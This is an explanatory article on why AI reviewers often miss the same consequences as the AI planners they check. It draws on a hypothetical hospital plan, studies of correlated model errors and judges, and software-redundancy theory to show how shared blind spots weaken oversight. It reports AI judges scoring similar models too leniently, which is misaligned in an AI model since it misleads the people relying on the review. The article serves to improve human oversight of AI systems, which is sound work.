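# Shared blind spots between AI planners and AI reviewers

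## Planners, reviewers and the consequences both can miss

AI systems can write plans for research projects, software changes and business operations, and a second AI system can summarize or check a plan before a person approves it. The second system protects people only if it catches what the first one missed, so when both tend to overlook the same things, the person approving the plan gets much less protection than they might expect from two separate steps.

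In a hypothetical case, a hospital group asks an AI system to cut the cost of storing medicines. The system proposes closing the local storerooms and keeping all drug stocks in one central warehouse, with daily deliveries by van. Its forty-page plan covers the budget, the schedule and the refrigeration, but doesn't mention a few rural clinics at the far end of a single road. When snow or a flood closes that road, those clinics will have no emergency supply, because the storeroom that used to hold it will be gone. The managers read only a one-page summary by a second AI system that shares its underlying model with the first. They approve the plan because every figure in the summary matches it, and the summary doesn't mention the clinics either.

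This is an honest miss. Neither system saw the consequence, so neither had anything to hide.

The planner is the system that writes the plan, and the summarizer is the system that condenses it for the managers. A reviewer is an AI system that looks for flaws or missing consequences in the plan. A summarizer is also a reviewer if people rely on it to point these out, as the hospital managers did, whether or not anyone decided that they should. A shared miss is a consequence that both the planner and the reviewer fail to notice.

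When an AI planner and an AI reviewer miss the same problem, the result looks like confirmation to managers, because two systems handled the plan and neither raised a concern. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026), an explainer on groups of AI agents, makes the same point about agents that check one another's work. If the agents fail together, an observer sees agreement, which is what the observer was hoping for.

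### What two models can share

Developers make a language model in two broad stages. The first and largest stage trains a network on an enormous body of general text to produce the base model. Most of the finished system's information about roads, drugs and clinics comes from this stage. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or an agent through further training on example answers, human ratings or automatic scores. Developers can build many finished models from one base model. A model family is a developer's line of models, which usually share data, methods or a base model.

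So the hospital's planner and summarizer could share all of their pretraining, even if one was later trained to draft plans and the other to condense documents. If the base model is poor at working out how centralizing stock affects a clinic behind a closed road, both finished models may have the same weakness.

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a Qwen3 model from Alibaba to write research plans and kept a second copy frozen as the grader. Because the two share an origin, the grader might well overlook what the planner overlooks. To counter this, they gave the grader ten requirements for each research goal, which another model had drawn from a published paper on the problem. The planner never saw this list. In the sample they print, half the requirements repeat demands stated in the goal, and the other half are things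 a good plan needs but the goal doesn't mention. Machine-learning experts preferred the trained planner's plans to the original model's for 70% of the goals.

The grader could assess the work because someone had already solved the problem and written down the solution. The hospital equivalent would be a checklist with the line "supply at each site when its road closes", but someone would have to notice that consequence before writing the line. Both copies of the model can still miss anything that isn't on the list.

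### Three things people call independence

When someone describes a reviewer as independent, it is worth asking what exactly differs.

The reviewer may be made or run by a different company than the planner. This matters for incentives, since a vendor has reasons to go easy on its own product, but it is weak evidence that the two models have different blind spots, the kinds of flaw a model systematically misses. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of dozens of models on a multiple-choice test. Two of the models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, had no public link that the researchers knew of, yet on the questions both got wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Guessing among the wrong options would have produced a match about 33% of the time. That pair is extreme, but models from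 different companies often make the same mistakes, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

A reviewer may differ from the planner only in its conversation or prompt, as when the planner's own model reviews the plan in a new session, without the exchange that produced it. This is sensible because a model that rereads its work in the same conversation sees all its earlier reasoning and may simply go along with it. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested the idea on 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation script with 150 planted errors. It measured performance by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. Review in a new session scored 28.6% and a single review in the old session scored 27.1%, a difference small enough to be chance. A second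 review in the old session did clearly worse, at 21.7%. A new session can therefore reduce the model's anchoring on its earlier reasoning, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks. The hospital's planner would have the same vague idea of rural roads in a new session.

A planner and a reviewer may also be independent in the sense that their errors fall on different cases. Only this kind of independence makes a reviewer catch what the planner missed. To measure it, one can list the consequences the planner overlooked and count how many the reviewer notices. Who built the reviewer and how it was prompted are not part of this measure, and are at most reasons to hope for a good result.

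*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) treats context, timing, role and model as four separate dimensions of independence. Its definition of the model dimension warns that models from different developers may still share training data and make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied panels of AI judges, models that grade the output of other models, and found that shared errors persisted across changes of model family, prompt style and training seed.

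It is not enough for a reviewer to make different errors from the planner. A weak reviewer can make mistakes unrelated to the planner's and still miss most of what the planner missed, because it misses most things.

### Wrong statements and missing consequences

A false statement in a plan gives the reader something to check. If the warehouse plan had said "No clinic is more than forty minutes from the warehouse," a manager could have looked at a map, and a reviewer without a map could at least have asked where the figure came from.

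When a plan omits a consequence, the text contains no sign of it. The reviewer can find it only by bringing a question from outside the document, such as what happens at each site on a day when the van can't get through. A topic's absence isn't suspicious in itself, because a forty-page plan leaves out many things, nearly all of them rightly.

A faithful summary of a plan repeats the plan's omissions. Anyone who checks the hospital summary line by line against the plan will find it correct, because that check detects only wrong statements. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, shows how badly a judge can do when the text it is given contains no trace of the fault. The experiment put faults into correct runs by AI agents and gave an AI judge only the user's request and the agent's final reply. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged. The judge flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults,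 depending on the type, but it flagged the clean runs at the same rates because the inputs were identical. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every fault of those four types and none of 100 clean runs.

That repair worked because the evidence existed elsewhere in the run. The hospital managers are worse off because the closed road is missing from the full forty pages as well as from the summary.

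Experiments on omissions mostly delete something that an author once wrote. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing text and some by removing it, and the seven that no AI system caught were all removals. One paper had lost its statement that the authors had disclosed all their measures and exclusions. Psychologists expect that statement and can notice its absence, but no convention requires a warehouse plan to discuss road closures. A consequence the planner never thought of is presumably harder to find than a deleted sentence, though Litvak's experiment cannot confirm this.

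Some gaps in a plan may be impossible to find by reading it. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes a system of AI critics used in 522 working sessions of financial analysis, with errors remaining in 7.9% of them. The paper attributes these errors to ambiguous requirements, personal preferences and special cases that needed context no critic had. This is a team's account of its own product, and the team may favor an explanation that doesn't fault the critics. But the explanation fits the clinics rather well. If only a clinic nurse knows that the road floods every spring, a better reviewer won't find that fact in the plan.

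### What the existing evidence measures

Most measurements of shared error come from tasks with an answer key, which plans don't have. Each kind of task also differs from plan review in its own way.

Multiple-choice tests offer the largest samples. Kim and colleagues used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on one public leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. But these tests always list the right answer among the options, while a planner or reviewer has to think of a consequence, such as rural clinics losing their emergency supply, without being shown it. The tests can therefore show whether two models choose the same answer, but not whether both fail to think of the same thing. Both models also do the same job in a test, while a planner drafts a plan and a reviewer searches it for problems. A model might forget the road while drafting but remember it at once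 when asked what could go wrong. The shared-error rates from tests could be too high for plan review for this reason, or too low because recognizing a right answer is usually easier than producing one.

Labelling tasks are narrower still. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Together, the nine carried about as much information as two independent voters. The correct label was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen, even on items where the annotators were badly split. Some of the shared errors may therefore come from models reading an ambiguous sentence in the same defensible way. That explanation doesn't apply to questions of fact, such as whether a clinic has adrenaline on the day the road closes.

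Forecasting sounds closer to foreseeing consequences. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions about events that had since been decided, and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome. Because all three models face the same outcome, surprises that nobody could have foreseen push the correlation up. For example, two forecasters who answered 50% every time would have errors that correlate at 1.

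Reviews of code and of scientific papers look much more like plan review, because the reviewer reads a whole document and has to write its own findings. But in Song's experiments, an AI system wrote the documents and the experimenter supplied the errors, and in Litvak's, the errors were added to existing papers. Because the errors were planted, such studies can't show whether the document's author would have overlooked them. They can show how much two reviewers' misses overlap, but not how much a reviewer's misses overlap with the planner's. Litvak adds that nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble natural ones, or how common each kind is.

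No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often an AI reviewer also misses the consequences that an AI planner missed in its own plan, though several come close.

*Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on grant proposals, which are plans for future work. The researchers damaged six real British proposals in 42 ways, such as removing key staff, the justification of costs or the expected outcomes. Three AI review set-ups caught 21.2% of the damage overall. The researchers suspect that models fill gaps from context when they should question them, which would also be a problem when reviewing warehouse plans. The low figure shows that these reviewers were weak, but the study can't show whether AI planners and reviewers share blind spots, because people wrote the proposals and all three set-ups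 used the same model family.

*Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) tested four models as judges of household action plans and four as planners, in every pairing. The judges flagged between 62% and 90% of the errors. However, the errors came from recordings of human operators, and the AI planners only applied the judges' corrections, so the results can't show what a planner and a judge overlook together.

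In *VerifyLLM* (2025), language models that wrote task plans for robots left out an average of 10 or 11 necessary actions per plan, including safety checks. The best AI verifier cut errors in the order of steps by nearly 40% compared with the best simpler method, but the average number of missing actions only fell from 10.38 to 10.17. This could be because the verifier misses the same things as the planner, or because it is bad at spotting gaps in anyone's plan. An average per plan can't distinguish between these explanations. Missing steps are also easier to spot than missing consequences, because the task implies which steps it needs.

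Some evaluations have no category for the hospital's problem. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) sorts planning errors into misunderstood goals, unfinished tasks, broken constraints, faulty logic, misused tools and invented facts. The warehouse plan does what the hospital group asked, within the limits it was given, and the harm to the clinics doesn't clearly fit any of these categories.

AI plan review is already in commercial use. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (January 2026) announced that Jules, the company's coding assistant, now has a second agent that examines every plan that goes ahead without human approval. Google reports 9.5% fewer failed tasks as a result. Software teams will usually notice a failed task, but a plan that succeeds while taking something away from people it never mentioned would not register as a failure. The announcement also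 gives no figure for how often the planner and critic miss the same problem.

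## Calculating what shared misses cost

A manager can calculate how often a planner and a reviewer will miss the same consequence from three numbers: how much the planner misses, how much the reviewer misses, and how much their misses overlap. The overlap can matter more than the reviewer's skill, and testing the reviewer alone won't reveal it.

### The probability of a shared miss

Suppose the hospital group's plans over several years have 1,000 consequences that someone ought to consider before approval. The planner misses a share p of them, and the reviewer, working on its own, would miss a share q. If the two sets of misses are independent, the reviewer misses a share q of the consequences the planner missed, so the share that both miss is p times q.

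If the misses are related, the product needs a correction. Give the planner a score of 1 for each consequence it misses and 0 for each one it catches, and score the reviewer the same way. Multiplying the two scores gives 1 only when both miss, so the average of the products is the share of shared misses. That average always equals pq plus the covariance of the two scores, which measures how far they rise and fall together. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, use the same equation for two versions of a program that fail on the same input. The error correlation φ is the covariance divided by the standard deviations of the two scores, which are √(p(1−p)) for the planner and √(q(1−q)) for the reviewer. So:

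P(both miss) = pq + φ√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

If a planner misses 10% of consequences and a reviewer misses 20%, the square root is 0.12. Out of 1,000 consequences, the planner misses 100. If φ is 0, both miss the same 2%, or 20 consequences, so the reviewer catches 80 of the planner's 100 misses. If φ is 0.4, both miss the same 6.8% (0.02 + 0.4 × 0.12), or 68 consequences, so the reviewer catches only 32.

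The conditional miss rate is the share of the planner's misses that the reviewer also misses, or P(both miss) divided by p. In this example, it rises from 20% to 68%. It is the figure to ask for when buying a review, because a reviewer adds protection only where the planner has missed a consequence.

An ordinary test of the reviewer would give the same result in both cases, since it misses 200 of the 1,000 consequences in each. With φ at 0.4, 68 of those are among the 100 the planner missed and 132 are among the 900 it covered. The reviewer therefore does fairly well on the consequences the planner had already covered, missing fewer than 15% of them.

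When the two miss rates differ, φ can't reach 1. In this example its maximum is 0.67, because at that value the reviewer already misses everything the planner missed. Many people would misread 0.67 as a fairly strong correlation that still leaves the reviewer some use.

Engineers who design backup equipment use a measure similar to the conditional miss rate, called the β-factor. It is the probability that when one component fails, the others have failed too from a common cause. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, cites hardware data with values between 0.07 and 0.4. His example is a system that needs at least two of its three components to work and may fail at most once in 1,000 demands. Each component could fail on 1.8% of demands if failures were independent, but with realistic shared failures the limit drops to about 0.5%.

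Littlewood also asks whether β stays the same as components improve. Engineers might remove the faults unique to each component and leave the common ones, which would then cause a larger share of the remaining failures. He found little hard evidence either way. The same doubt applies when a developer replaces a reviewer with a better model. Reducing q from 20% to 10% helps little if the new model still misses whatever the planner misses.

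### When a weaker reviewer catches more

Suppose the hospital group has a planner that misses 10% of consequences and must choose between two reviewers. The first also misses 10%, but its errors correlate with the planner's (φ = 0.5). The second misses 35%, and its errors are unrelated to the planner's. The first reviewer would score much higher on any general test.

The stronger reviewer does worse than the weaker, independent one on the consequences that the planner misses. The stronger reviewer and the planner both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%, of all consequences, which gives the reviewer a conditional miss rate of 55%. The independent reviewer's conditional miss rate is 35%, the same as its overall rate. Out of every 100 consequences that the planner misses, the stronger reviewer catches 45 and the independent one catches 65.

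The result flips if the stronger reviewer's errors are only mildly correlated with the planner's. With a φ of 0.2, the reviewer's conditional miss rate falls to 28%, and it catches 72 of the 100. The break-even point is a φ of about 0.28, so a manager who knows only that the errors are "somewhat correlated" can't tell which reviewer to choose.

These are the results for a planner that misses 10%:

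| Reviewer's own miss rate | φ with the planner | Both miss | Conditional miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 2.8% | 28% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 20% | 0 | 2.0% | 20% |
| 20% | 0.4 | 6.8% | 68% |
| 35% | 0 | 3.5% | 35% |

Littlewood and colleagues describe the same trade-off for a manager who must choose methods for writing two versions of a program. Pairing the best method with a very different one can make the pair worse if the different one produces much less reliable programs. But two mediocre methods can beat the two best ones if their failures overlap less. The manager would need detailed figures to tell which case applies, and Littlewood and colleagues note that such figures are usually missing.

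The calculation treats every consequence as equally important. If some would do far more harm than others, one can weight each by its harm, so that p becomes the share of total harm that the planner overlooks. The formula still works, but φ may change substantially, because the planner and reviewer might miss different minor consequences but the same serious ones.

### Condorcet's theorem and the effective number of votes

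The hope that more reviewers will mean fewer mistakes has a mathematical basis in the first jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, the theorem applies when a group chooses between two options, such as guilty or innocent, by majority vote. Each voter must be more likely right than wrong, and the voters must be independent, so that one voter's mistake gives no hint about whether another is mistaken. Under these conditions, larger groups are right more often, and the chance of a right decision approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a group of three is right 78% of the time and a group of nine 90%.

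Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence premise "notoriously violated". They start from premises they find easier to defend and prove a more modest theorem, that large crowds do better than small groups but remain fallible.

Plan review also differs from Condorcet's set-up in that jurors know what question they are voting on. Nobody asks the hospital's reviewers whether a closed road would cut off the rural clinics. If only one of nine reviewers thinks of it, a majority vote would discard the finding. For omissions, it makes more sense to count a consequence as caught if any reviewer raises it, and then check whether it is real.

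Majority votes still matter where reviewers judge a stated question, and there the effective number of votes is a handy way to express what correlation costs. If k voters' errors have the same variance and each pair has the same correlation φ, the variance of their average error is (1+(k−1)φ)/k times the variance of a single voter's error. For n independent voters, the factor is 1/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent voters who would be worth as much as the panel:

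effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k−1)φ)

When φ is 0.4, two voters count as 1.4 independent ones, nine count as 2.1 and a hundred count as 2.5. The limit for a panel of any size is 1/φ, which is 2.5 here. Kohli found that nine models with an average φ of 0.39 gave two effective votes.

The formula is only approximate if some pairs overlap much more than others. It also describes the error of an average, so it can be badly wrong about the chance that everyone misses the same thing. If two reviewers each miss 1% of consequences, with a φ of 0.4, about 0.41% of consequences are missed by both. Treating them as 1.4 independent reviewers gives 0.14%, about a third of the true figure.

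### Why separate systems fail on the same cases

φ measures how far misses coincide without explaining why they do. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, offered an explanation that needs no contact between the systems and no common origin.

Eckhardt and Lee were studying N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the versions vote on each output. They doubted that a single correlation figure could capture the risk of joint failure, since that risk varies from input to input. In their model, each input has a difficulty, which is the share of all the programs people might write for the task that would fail on it. Two teams working separately each produce a random draw from those possible programs. On an input where 60% of programs fail, both teams' programs fail with probability 0.6 × 0.6. Their failures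 are therefore independent for any known input, but not when the input is also drawn at random.

The same reasoning applies to reviewers. Suppose 90% of a plan's consequences are easy to spot, and each reviewer misses 2% of them. The other 10% are hard, and each reviewer misses 60% of them. A single reviewer then misses 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.60, or 7.8% of all consequences. If two reviewers' misses were unrelated, both would miss 0.078², or about 0.6%. But the same consequences are hard for both reviewers, so both miss an easy one with probability 0.02², or 0.0004, and a hard one with probability 0.60², or 0.36. The weighted average is about 3.6%, six times as much.

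The two reviewers in this example don't influence each other, but a miss by the first is evidence that the consequence is hard. The first reviewer misses 78 of every 1,000 consequences, and 60 of those 78 are hard, so a consequence it misses has a 77% chance of being hard. The second reviewer will therefore miss it about 47% of the time, compared with 7.8% for a consequence picked at random. Littlewood gives the example of two emergency cooling pumps. If one fails to start, conditions are probably bad for pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too.

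In general, the probability that both fail equals the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. Failures are independent only if every case is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. Reviewers who rarely miss anything can still miss the same few things. In the example, φ is 0.42, which comes entirely from the difference between easy and hard consequences. Any effect of shared training would add to that.

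Adding reviewers helps much less than one would expect. The hospital group would need ten such reviewers to bring the consequences that everyone misses below 0.1%, but would calculate that it needed only three if it assumed independence. Eckhardt and Lee found a similar gap in an example that used difficulties they had made up but thought reasonable. They wanted a system of voting programs to fail less than once in a billion runs. This would take five versions if failures were independent, but 17 under the model.

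Majority voting can even increase the miss rate. Suppose reviewers vote on each consequence once someone has named it, with the same miss rates as before. A single reviewer misses 7.8%, and a panel of three misses 6.6%. As the panel grows further, it catches nearly all the easy consequences, but it almost certainly outvotes anyone who sees a hard one, because most reviewers get those wrong. A very large panel misses 10%, more than one reviewer alone. Eckhardt and Lee show that this can happen whenever more than half the population fails on some of the cases, even if the average reviewer is right 92% of the time, well above the 50% threshold in Condorcet's theorem.

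### Methods with different weaknesses

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, all the programs come from one population, so different teams find the same things hard. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) drops that restriction. In its model, teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing, draw their programs from different populations, and each method has its own pattern of difficulty. This model fits a planner and a reviewer better, since drafting a plan and searching it for problems may make different things hard to see.

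The variance in the formula now becomes a covariance. The probability that both methods fail is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance between their patterns of difficulty. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If one method tends to be strong where the other is weak, the two fail together less often than independent methods with the same average miss rates would.

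Suppose one reviewer struggles with transport and another with drug regulations. Each topic accounts for 10% of the consequences, and each reviewer misses 60% of its difficult topic and 2% of everything else. Each still misses 7.8% overall, as before. But the probability that both miss any given transport or regulatory consequence is now 0.60 × 0.02. Across all topics, only about 0.27% of consequences get past both reviewers. That figure would be 0.6% if their misses were unrelated and 3.6% if they had the same weak topic.

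Littlewood and colleagues argue that two systems from different methods should do better than two from the same method, even if the methods' patterns of difficulty overlap, provided the methods are equally reliable. This holds when either system can raise the alarm. With two-out-of-three voting, one can construct cases where more diversity makes the result worse.

Littlewood and colleagues are more doubtful about doing better than independence in practice. Littlewood and Miller found a negative correlation in data from one experiment in which researchers had planted errors, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case "rather a contrived one". They saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. A hospital group that assigns one reviewer to transport and another to regulations has a sensible reason to hope they will miss different errors, but it would still have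 to check whether they do.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reports the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. The researchers gave the same specification to nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each student wrote a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile.

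Every program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers used a different set of tests for each program, so that a shared set wouldn't filter out faults the programs had in common. They then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests elsewhere.

The 27 programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were unrelated. Three programs failed together on 343 of those inputs, four on 242, and eight on two.

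All the common faults in the researchers' preliminary analysis turned up at both universities, which is evidence against shared coursework as the cause. One Virginia program failed on 323 of the million inputs, and one Irvine program failed on 936, including all 323. As a reviewer of the Virginia program, the Irvine program would have had a miss rate below 0.1% but a conditional miss rate of 100%. The φ for this pair is only 0.59.

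Some of the shared faults were omissions. The specification required the programs to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle formed at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer left out the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson attribute this to an incomplete analysis of the possible cases, which would also describe a warehouse plan that leaves out a closed road.

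About half of the faults affected two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, which is Eckhardt and Lee's explanation. They also suggest that compilers and testing may remove one-off mistakes but leave shared ones. If so, a carefully tested AI reviewer's remaining misses could overlap more with the planner's than a carelessly tested one's would.

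The experiment drew sharp criticism, mostly from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students. They argued that the programs came from a casual classroom process with too little testing, and that the problem was small and left little room for different solutions. They thought a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own experiment with six programs, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

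In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of two programs, had made both programs fail on the same inputs. The UCLA group hadn't published an analysis of joint failures. The UCLA specification also prescribed algorithms and data structures in detail, so its six programs had less room to differ. As for quality, Knight and Leveson's 27 programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, while those in an earlier UCLA experiment failed on 27%, though Knight and Leveson concede that the UCLA test inputs may have been unusually hard. A NASA group later tested 20 programs developed by a method close to UCLA's and also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

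The reply is convincing on the statistics, and the NASA result makes it hard to blame the findings on one careless class. Some of the criticism is still valid. The programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, and most of the students who wrote them had worked as programmers for less than a year. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they tested, and neither they nor their critics studied anything like a plan with an open-ended list of consequences. However, two AI models built on the same base model start with much more in common than the students did, since the students were educated separately and in many cases had never met.

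N-version programming has attracted new interest now that language models write code cheaply, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), and the 1986 results give some reason for it. Littlewood and colleagues report that two-out-of-three voting was ten times as reliable as a single program, on average, across all possible sets of three from the 27 programs. But some sets were considerably less reliable than some single programs. The average is a reason to try a second system, but a manager also needs to know how the particular planner and reviewer fail together.

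## Measuring whether two models make the same errors

The formulas for shared misses require φ, which must be estimated from two models' answers. How often the models agree doesn't measure φ, because accurate models agree on most questions even if their errors are unrelated.

Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated. Both are right on 81% of questions (0.9 × 0.9) and both are wrong on 1%, so they are right or wrong together on 82%. For two models that are each right half the time, the same calculation gives 50%. If a pair were right or wrong together on 84% of questions, that would be close to chance for the first two models but would suggest that the errors of the second two overlap heavily.

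### Four measures on one example

Two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. Both are right on 72% of the questions and both are wrong on 12%, so each is the only one right on another 8%. They give the same wrong answer on 9% of the questions.

The simplest measure is agreement when both are wrong, which Kim and colleagues used because it leaves out the questions that both models get right:

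agreement when both are wrong = P(same wrong answer) / P(both wrong) = 0.09 / 0.12 = 0.75

Guessing would again give about 0.33.

Error consistency ignores which wrong answer each model gave. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced it to find out whether image-recognition networks and people fail on the same pictures. The observed overlap is the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong, here 0.72 + 0.12 = 0.84. If a and b are the two accuracies, unrelated errors would give:

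expected overlap = ab + (1−a)(1−b) = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68

error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.50

The pair therefore has half of the possible overlap beyond chance. A value of 0 means the overlap is what chance would produce, and a negative value means the models tend to fail on different questions.

For φ, p and q are again the two error rates:

φ = (P(both wrong) − pq) / √(p(1−p)q(1−q)) = (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.50

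The two results match because error consistency is also a rescaled covariance. They are always equal when the models are equally accurate, and otherwise error consistency is closer to zero.

Both measures count two wrong answers as a match even when the answers differ. Chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), a measure from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, counts only identical answers. The observed agreement in the example is 0.72 + 0.09 = 0.81. CAPA assumes that independent models would spread their errors evenly over the wrong options, so with k options:

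expected agreement = ab + (1−a)(1−b)/(k−1) = 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653

CAPA = (0.81 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.45

This all-or-nothing version treats each model as certain of its answer. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option. For each question, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds the products, which gives the chance that an answer drawn from each model would match. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, and each model's average probability for the correct option replaces its accuracy. The full version can distinguish a near-tie from a real disagreement. If one model splits two options 49 to 51 and the other splits them 51 to 49, their top answers differ even though their probabilities are nearly the same.

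Using probabilities also lowers CAPA values. Even two copies of one model have a CAPA below 1 if the model is uncertain, because two draws from the same probabilities can differ. Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon3 7B, two mid-sized assistants from different developers, had a CAPA of 0.17, which isn't directly comparable to a φ of 0.17.

| Measure | Value in the example | Value if errors were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
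| Same answer | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Error consistency | 0.50 | 0 |
| φ | 0.50 | 0 |
| CAPA, all-or-nothing | 0.45 | 0 |
| Conditional miss rate | 0.60 | 0.20 |

### Using the numbers to choose a reviewer

Suppose the first model is the planner and the second is the reviewer. Out of 100 questions, the planner gets 20 wrong. On those 20, the reviewer gives the right answer to 8, the planner's wrong answer to 9 and a different wrong answer to 3. If the errors are false statements in a plan, the 3 different wrong answers still help, because even a mistaken objection gives a manager a reason to check. The reviewer therefore lets 9 of the 20 errors through, or 45%. If the errors are omissions, the reviewer either notices them or doesn't, so those 3 also count as misses and the figure rises to 60%.

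CAPA's distinction between different wrong answers doesn't help with omissions, because a reviewer either catches an omission or misses it. With only those two outcomes, all-or-nothing CAPA is the same as error consistency.

How often two models agree when both are wrong doesn't measure how often both are wrong. The agreement would still be 0.75 if both were wrong on only 1% of questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on a legal benchmark and found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Yet on 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. A manager who saw only the 87% might wrongly conclude that a second model was useless.

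Error consistency and φ are better for comparing pairs of models, but both can be low even when the reviewer catches nothing that the planner missed. If the planner misses 10% of consequences and the reviewer misses the same 10% plus another 40%, error consistency is 0.20 and φ is 0.33.

Both measures also give the same value whichever model does the reviewing, but the share of errors caught can depend on which model reviews. In *EpiLens* (2026), two Gemini models labelled the geography of 122 scientific papers in five runs each. The larger model made an error on 12 papers in at least one run and the smaller on 23, with 11 papers in common. If each model, as a reviewer, missed errors on exactly the papers it had got wrong itself, the smaller would miss 92% of the larger one's errors, but the larger would miss only 48% of the smaller one's.

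Some evidence suggests that a second model adds more when its errors are less consistent with the first model's. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) compared six set-ups in which an AI auditor's verdicts replaced those of an AI judge. The set-up whose errors were least consistent with the judge's (0.34) gained 10.0 points, while the most consistent one (0.65) gained 3.0. The paper rightly calls this an observation rather than a law, since the comparison covers only six set-ups and two judges.

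When a test includes both sound and flawed plans, false alarms and misses should be reported separately. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that overall agreement mixes the two kinds of error in proportions that depend on the test cases. Two reviewers could raise different false alarms and still approve the same flawed plans. The paper recommends using agreement measures only as a first screen.

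Small tests also produce large correlations by chance. If two reviewers' misses are unrelated, φ will fall between about −0.36 and 0.36 in 95% of tests with 30 known consequences. With 160 consequences, the range narrows to about ±0.15. Geirhos and colleagues recommend simulating independent observers to find such ranges for error consistency, because the formula many papers used was wrong.

These measures help explain a bad result or screen candidates before anyone has collected the planner's misses, but none of them replaces the conditional miss rate.

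### Similar judges and similar mistakes

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* tested whether similarity affects how one model judges another. Nine judges from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families graded 39 models on 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. Each model answered the questions once with the options and once in free text. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to calculate the similarity (CAPA) between each judge and each model. The judges then decided, without an answer key, whether each free-text answer was right.

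Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Much of this could be legitimate, since a capable judge resembles other capable models, which deserve high scores. With the graded model's accuracy controlled for, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's, although on the multiple-choice version the Llama model had scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%.

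So a reviewer that resembles the planner may miss particular flaws and also rate the whole plan too highly. The experiment doesn't prove that similarity causes the leniency. Proving that would require making a judge less similar to a model without making it less capable, which the paper calls an open problem.

The second experiment used weak-to-strong training, in which a larger "student" model learns from the answers of a smaller "teacher" and often outperforms it. The researchers trained 12 student-teacher pairs on 15 language tasks. Before training, the students averaged 75.1% accuracy, 4.1 points below their teachers. Training raised the students' accuracy by 7.4 points, with the largest gains on tasks where student and teacher made different errors. The correlation between the similarity of their errors and the student's gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy.

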